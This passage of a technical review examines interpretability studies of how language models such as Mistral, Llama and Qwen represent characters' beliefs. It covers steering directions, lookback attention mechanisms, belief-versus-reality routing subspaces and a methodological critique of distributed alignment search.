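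$$r_{l+1} = r_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h \left( \mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h r_l) + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h \right)$$

Here *σ* is how much the head's activations normally vary along *θ*, and *α* sets the strength of the push. They tried four directions: a random one, the direction for "true for the protagonist", the direction for "false for the oracle", and the four-way probe's direction for "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle" (the joint direction). The table gives the percentages of forward-belief questions each model answered correctly and of stories for which it got both versions right.

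| Direction added | Mistral, true belief | Mistral, false belief | Mistral, both | DeepSeek, true belief | DeepSeek, false belief | DeepSeek, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| True for the protagonist | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| False for the oracle | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Joint | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

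Intervening along the joint direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs, while intervening along a random direction had no effect. The joint direction did not damage the model in general, since its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 57.5% to 57.7%. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the direction plays a pivotal role in the model's reasoning about other minds.

But the gain came with a loss of ten points on true beliefs. This is what we would see if steering mainly made the old state a more attractive answer, whatever Noor saw. Unsteered, Mistral named the old state in 33% of false-belief stories and about 5% of true-belief ones, if we assume that every wrong answer named the other state. Adding the same amount, 1.3, to the log odds of the old state in both conditions gives

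$$33\% \to 64\%, \qquad 5\% \to 16\%$$

The observed figures are 66% and 15%. The calculation is rough, because stories differ and Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the drop on true beliefs to invalid answers. Still, a constant push towards the old state reproduces nearly all of the result without making the model better at detecting whether Noor saw the swap.

DeepSeek's results support the same conclusion. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose by 27 points, but the share of stories where it got both versions right rose by only one point. The share where it got the false belief right and the true belief wrong rose from 10% to 36%. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' "think vector" also improved false-belief answers but worsened true-belief ones.

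Some of Mistral's gain may come from correcting option letters rather than from handling beliefs better. Zhu and colleagues list the answers that changed, and in three of the first nine false-belief examples, the unsteered model had already described the belief correctly but gave it the wrong option letter. For instance, it wrote that a chef called Juan believes his tomatoes are ripe and perfect but labeled this "b" instead of "a", and steering corrected the letter.

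### Belief, or "unseen, old state"?

The class behind the joint direction, as the truth table showed, is simply "missed the change, old state". In an additive code, with *p* for access and *q* for the statement, the four-way probe's weights for this class point along

$$-p - q$$

Steering along this direction in effect gives the model two signals, "Noor did not see the change" and "the old state". Either could move the answer towards oat milk, even if nothing in the model represents what Noor believes.

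This rival reading also fits the other rows of the table. The direction for "false for the oracle" is −*q*, the old state alone, and it had a smaller effect on Mistral's false-belief answers. The protagonist direction should contain little of either *p* or *q*, since neither predicts the protagonist label in a balanced set of stories. This direction is the most specific to the belief label, but it did not help Mistral. Zhu and colleagues suggest that strong oracle signals may have overpowered it. It is also unclear what pushing along this direction should do. The direction means "this statement is true for her", and when a question offers two statements, making both seem truer gives the model no reason to choose either.

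The joint direction raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy by 17 points more than −*q* alone did, without further lowering its true-belief accuracy. This fits the rival reading less well, because making the model treat Noor as having missed the swap should have lowered accuracy on the stories in which she saw it. However, the heads and strength used may have differed between the two directions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the direction itself.

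Zhu and colleagues offer two further arguments that the direction represents belief. For the first, they traced which words in a story most affect an activation's position along the joint direction. These were the words describing the character's desire and first action, the event, and whether she perceived it. A reader needs these words to infer her belief, but a head that encodes only "unseen, old state" would also depend on the event and whether she perceived it.

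They also applied the direction to other tasks. On ToMi, it raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0%. On BigToM's backward-belief questions, where the model infers a belief from an action, false-belief accuracy rose from 22% to 38% and true-belief accuracy fell from 91% to 73%. A direction trained on that task raised false-belief accuracy to 44% but lowered true-belief accuracy to 61%, so the model lost more on true beliefs than it gained on false ones. This transfer shows that the direction isn't tied to one template, but a direction that made the model prefer the old state would transfer too.

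Asking the steered model what is really in the pitcher would separate the two readings. If the joint direction only pushes the model towards the old state, it should start to answer "oat milk" to this question too. If the direction concerns Noor's belief, the factual answer should stay the same. Steering along −*p* and −*q* separately would show how much each contributes.

Researchers could also learn a direction from the phone-call stories described earlier. Noor doesn't see the swap in any of them, so the direction can't encode whether she saw it. If intervening on it also changed the answers in stories without a phone call, but left factual answers alone, the model would be using something that both seeing and hearing can change, which is much closer to a belief.

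### How Llama looks up a belief

Steering shows that changing a model's activations can change its answer, but it provides little evidence about the steps that normally lead to the answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used interchange interventions to reconstruct those steps. They wrote out an algorithm the model might be following, used it to predict the answer after each swap of activations, and measured how often the model's answer matched.

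Their dataset, CausalToM, consists of stories with two characters, two objects and two states. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what one character believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that character has no way of knowing. Some stories add sentences about visibility, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with further results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Each experiment used 80 samples that the model answered correctly.

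According to Prakash and colleagues, the model gives each character, object and state an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. At each state's token, the model then stores the IDs of the character and object that go with that state, so the activation at "beer" encodes that beer goes with the first character and the first object. When a question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their IDs to the last token and uses them to find the matching state.

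They call this operation a lookback. An earlier token holds an address next to some content, and a later token holds a pointer that matches the address. In an attention head, the weight that token *t* gives to an earlier token *s* is

$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad q_t = W_Q\, r_t, \quad k_s = W_K\, r_s$$

where *r* is a token's residual stream and *d* is the length of the two vectors. The pointer shapes the query *q* and the address shapes the key *k*. When they match, the head attends to the earlier token and copies its content forward. The model does this twice, first to find the ID of the right state and then to fetch the word itself.

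The best evidence is an experiment by Prakash and colleagues in which the model's answer changed to a word that was wrong for both stories. In the original story, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second, and the question is about Carla's cup. In the donor story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the donor into the original. When they copied it from layer 56 onwards, the model output "tea", as expected if the activation already held the answer. But when they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model output "beer". At that depth the activation apparently held only "the first state", which is beer in the original story.

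Similar swaps located the earlier steps. The characters' and objects' own tokens carry their IDs in layers 20 to 34, and the state tokens hold the combined record in layers 33 to 38. The order in which a text mentions things is a nuisance for experimenters, but these models also seem to use it as an address for finding the right answer.

### Access as a working part of the computation

When one character can observe the other, the model uses a third lookback. Prakash and colleagues took pairs of stories that differed in whether one character could observe the other's actions. They copied activations from the story where she could into the story where she couldn't, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the state she would have observed.

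Copying the activations of the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying those of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Neither was enough in the layers between, but copying both together worked from layer 10 onwards. Prakash and colleagues infer that the model looks back from the question to the visibility sentence between layers 24 and 31. Copying only one set of activations in those layers breaks the match between pointer and address. They don't know exactly what the model retrieves, though early evidence suggests it is the ordering ID of the observed character.

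In these models, then, information about access helps produce the answer rather than merely correlating with belief in the dataset. This supports the view that access is a component of belief tracking, but the experiment can't distinguish belief from access. No character in CausalToM holds a false belief, because nothing changes after a container has been filled. Each character either knows what is inside or has no belief about it. The prompt also states the access rule that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, which does include false beliefs, but access determines belief in those stories too.

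The mechanism may also help explain the modest accuracy of protagonist probes. Llama retrieves a character's belief once the question has named that character, but Zhu and colleagues' statements don't mention Noor. If Mistral works like Llama, it may not have retrieved her belief at the token where the probes were applied. Nobody has tested this, but a first step would be to train the same probes on statements with and without "Noor believes".

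The phone-call stories would also allow an interchange between two stories that match in whether she saw the event. If copying activations from the story with the call into the one without it made the model answer "almond milk", those activations would have to contain information other than whether she saw the event. Repeating this at each layer would show whether testimony and sight affect the answer through a common variable or separately.

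### Stated and inferred beliefs

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele and colleagues compared two ways a model can attribute a belief. The text may state the belief, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", or the model may have to infer it from who saw whom paint the cup. The answer is a colour in both cases, so the same intervention can be tried on both.

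Pythia-2.8b, like Qwen2.5-3B, relied on recency when the painting orders were compared. Its accuracy halved when the painter the observer saw acted first. Inferred-belief items always contained two colours so that a model could not succeed by copying the only colour in the text. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% when the text contained one colour and 28% when it contained two.

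Changing who was seen reversed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases, as described earlier. When the text stated the belief, a sentence about visibility rarely changed the answer, which stayed the same in every case for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B and in 95% of cases for Mistral-7B. A model can therefore answer a question about belief without using access if the text supplies the answer. The tests show that inferred beliefs depend on access, but they can't show where in the model this happens because they changed the wording and not the activations.

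Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which keeps the model fixed and adjusts a set of directions in *R* until swapping the activation along them makes the model give the donor's answer. They trained one subspace on stated beliefs and another on inferred beliefs, then applied each to the other kind. They measured transfer as the share of its original effect that a subspace retained, after subtracting the effect of a random subspace.

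In models without instruction training, transfer between stated and inferred beliefs ranged from 74% to 97%. The subspaces for the two kinds of belief had eight dimensions each and shared about three. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the subspace for inferred beliefs retained 89% of its effect when applied to stated beliefs, but the subspace for stated beliefs retained only 47% when applied to inferred ones. These models thus seem to represent a believed colour in much the same place whether the belief is stated or inferred, with some additional structure for inferred beliefs.

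### One subspace for the colour, another for whose colour it is

The shared subspace might represent Anna's belief or just a colour. To find out, Steele and colleagues used texts in which Anna believes the cup is blue but it is red, and asked about either her belief or its real colour. A subspace trained to change the answer about her belief changed the answer about the real colour almost as well, and vice versa. Transfer was 95% in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B, and was similar when they used materials instead of colours.

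This subspace therefore holds the colour without marking whose colour it is. Their clause probe, discussed earlier, could decode from the same tokens whether a colour belonged to the belief or to reality, but the subspace that controls the answer didn't use that information to select between the two.

Steele and colleagues found the selection at the last token of the question. The unfinished sentence "The cup is" could concern either Anna's belief or the facts, and the models usually complete it with the real colour, red. Steele and colleagues took a second text that states a belief about another object in another colour, such as a green bowl, and copied a small part of its activation into the last token of the unfinished sentence. If that part held a colour, the answer should become "green". If it held an instruction to report the belief, the answer should become "blue", the colour Anna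 believes the cup to be. The answer was "blue" in every case.

A matching subspace switched answers from belief to reality. The two subspaces were nearly at right angles, and using one in place of the other produced at most 28% of the effect. Steele and colleagues call them routers because they determine which stored colour the model gives as its answer.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the belief router also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't just detect the word "believes". A harder problem is that these texts state both the belief and the fact. The router may only select the clause that describes Anna's view, without helping to work out what she believes. Steele and colleagues' companion study found a similar mechanism for paintings, dreams and the past, which suggests that it isn't specific to minds. It is still unknown whether the router also separates reality from beliefs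 that the model has inferred from a character's access to information.

Results for nested beliefs were mixed. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the subspace for Ben's belief kept 90% of its effect when the question was what Anna thinks Ben believes. Qwen2.5-14B had a separate router for the nested question. Steele and colleagues treat both findings as preliminary because each comes from a single model.

### Removing the routers

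Copying activations shows that a subspace can control the answer, but the copied values may affect the answer through a path the model doesn't ordinarily use. To check this, Steele and colleagues removed each router's subspace from otherwise unchanged activations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Question about | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | belief | 95.6% | 0.0% |
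| OLMo-2-7B | reality | 100.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | reality | 77% | 2% |

Removing one router shifted the models' answers towards the competing colour, so it did not merely confuse them. Removing the other router or a random subspace of the same size had little effect. These results are good evidence that the models rely on the routers in normal use, although Qwen2.5-7B answered only 60% of the belief questions correctly before any removal.

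One control failed in the Qwen models. Copying the belief router's part into a question that already asked about a belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some answers. Steele and colleagues attribute this to donor activations that differ slightly from those the model normally produces at that point. The same check was uninformative in Mistral because the result was barely better than with a random subspace.

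The experiments also covered a narrow range of texts and models. They used three basic templates with a few colours and short names, and the subspace tests had 72 to 96 items. The interventions covered only models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B met the researchers' accuracy requirements for both kinds of question on only one of five samples of items, whereas Qwen2.5-14B met them on all five.

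### Can the search create what it finds?

Distributed alignment search learns which part of the activation to swap, so it might construct a pattern that the model doesn't use. This problem is severe if the search can transform the activations with any reversible function before swapping some of the transformed numbers and transforming them back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any chosen algorithm for the task there is a function that makes the network appear to follow it.

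The main assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. The function can then identify each input from its activation and rearrange that activation so that any variable in the algorithm has its own coordinates. After the swap, it can map the result to an activation that makes the network produce the required output. The function may therefore perform all of the algorithm's computation. A probe with a hidden layer has the same problem on a smaller scale when it combines *a* and *s* itself.

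Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They tested models on completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", where the answer is the other person in the story. With a flexible nonlinear function, swaps produced the predicted answer 100% of the time in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear functions, the swaps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

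Steele and colleagues reply that their method is linear, so the proof doesn't apply to it. They also subtract the effect of random subspaces, and they point to results one wouldn't expect from a mere fit. They found the belief subspace without using answers about reality, yet it controlled those answers too. The two routers did different jobs, and removing them from normal processing had the predicted effect.

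This is a reasonable answer to the theorem, but not a conclusive one. Sutter and colleagues note that even linear functions sometimes produced the predicted answer more often than the model itself solved the task, so a linear function may also learn part of the task. They also found that their nonlinear functions failed on names that hadn't appeared in training. Steele and colleagues tested on new items, but these came from the same small set of words. A stricter test would be to learn the subspaces on some names and colours and apply them to others without further training.

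The objection has less force against Prakash and colleagues' main results. They found the same effects when they copied a token's entire residual stream, which requires no learned function. This method is less precise, because the residual stream carries everything the model has stored at that token. Copying the activations for the whole visibility sentence can show that the model uses something in them, but not which variable.
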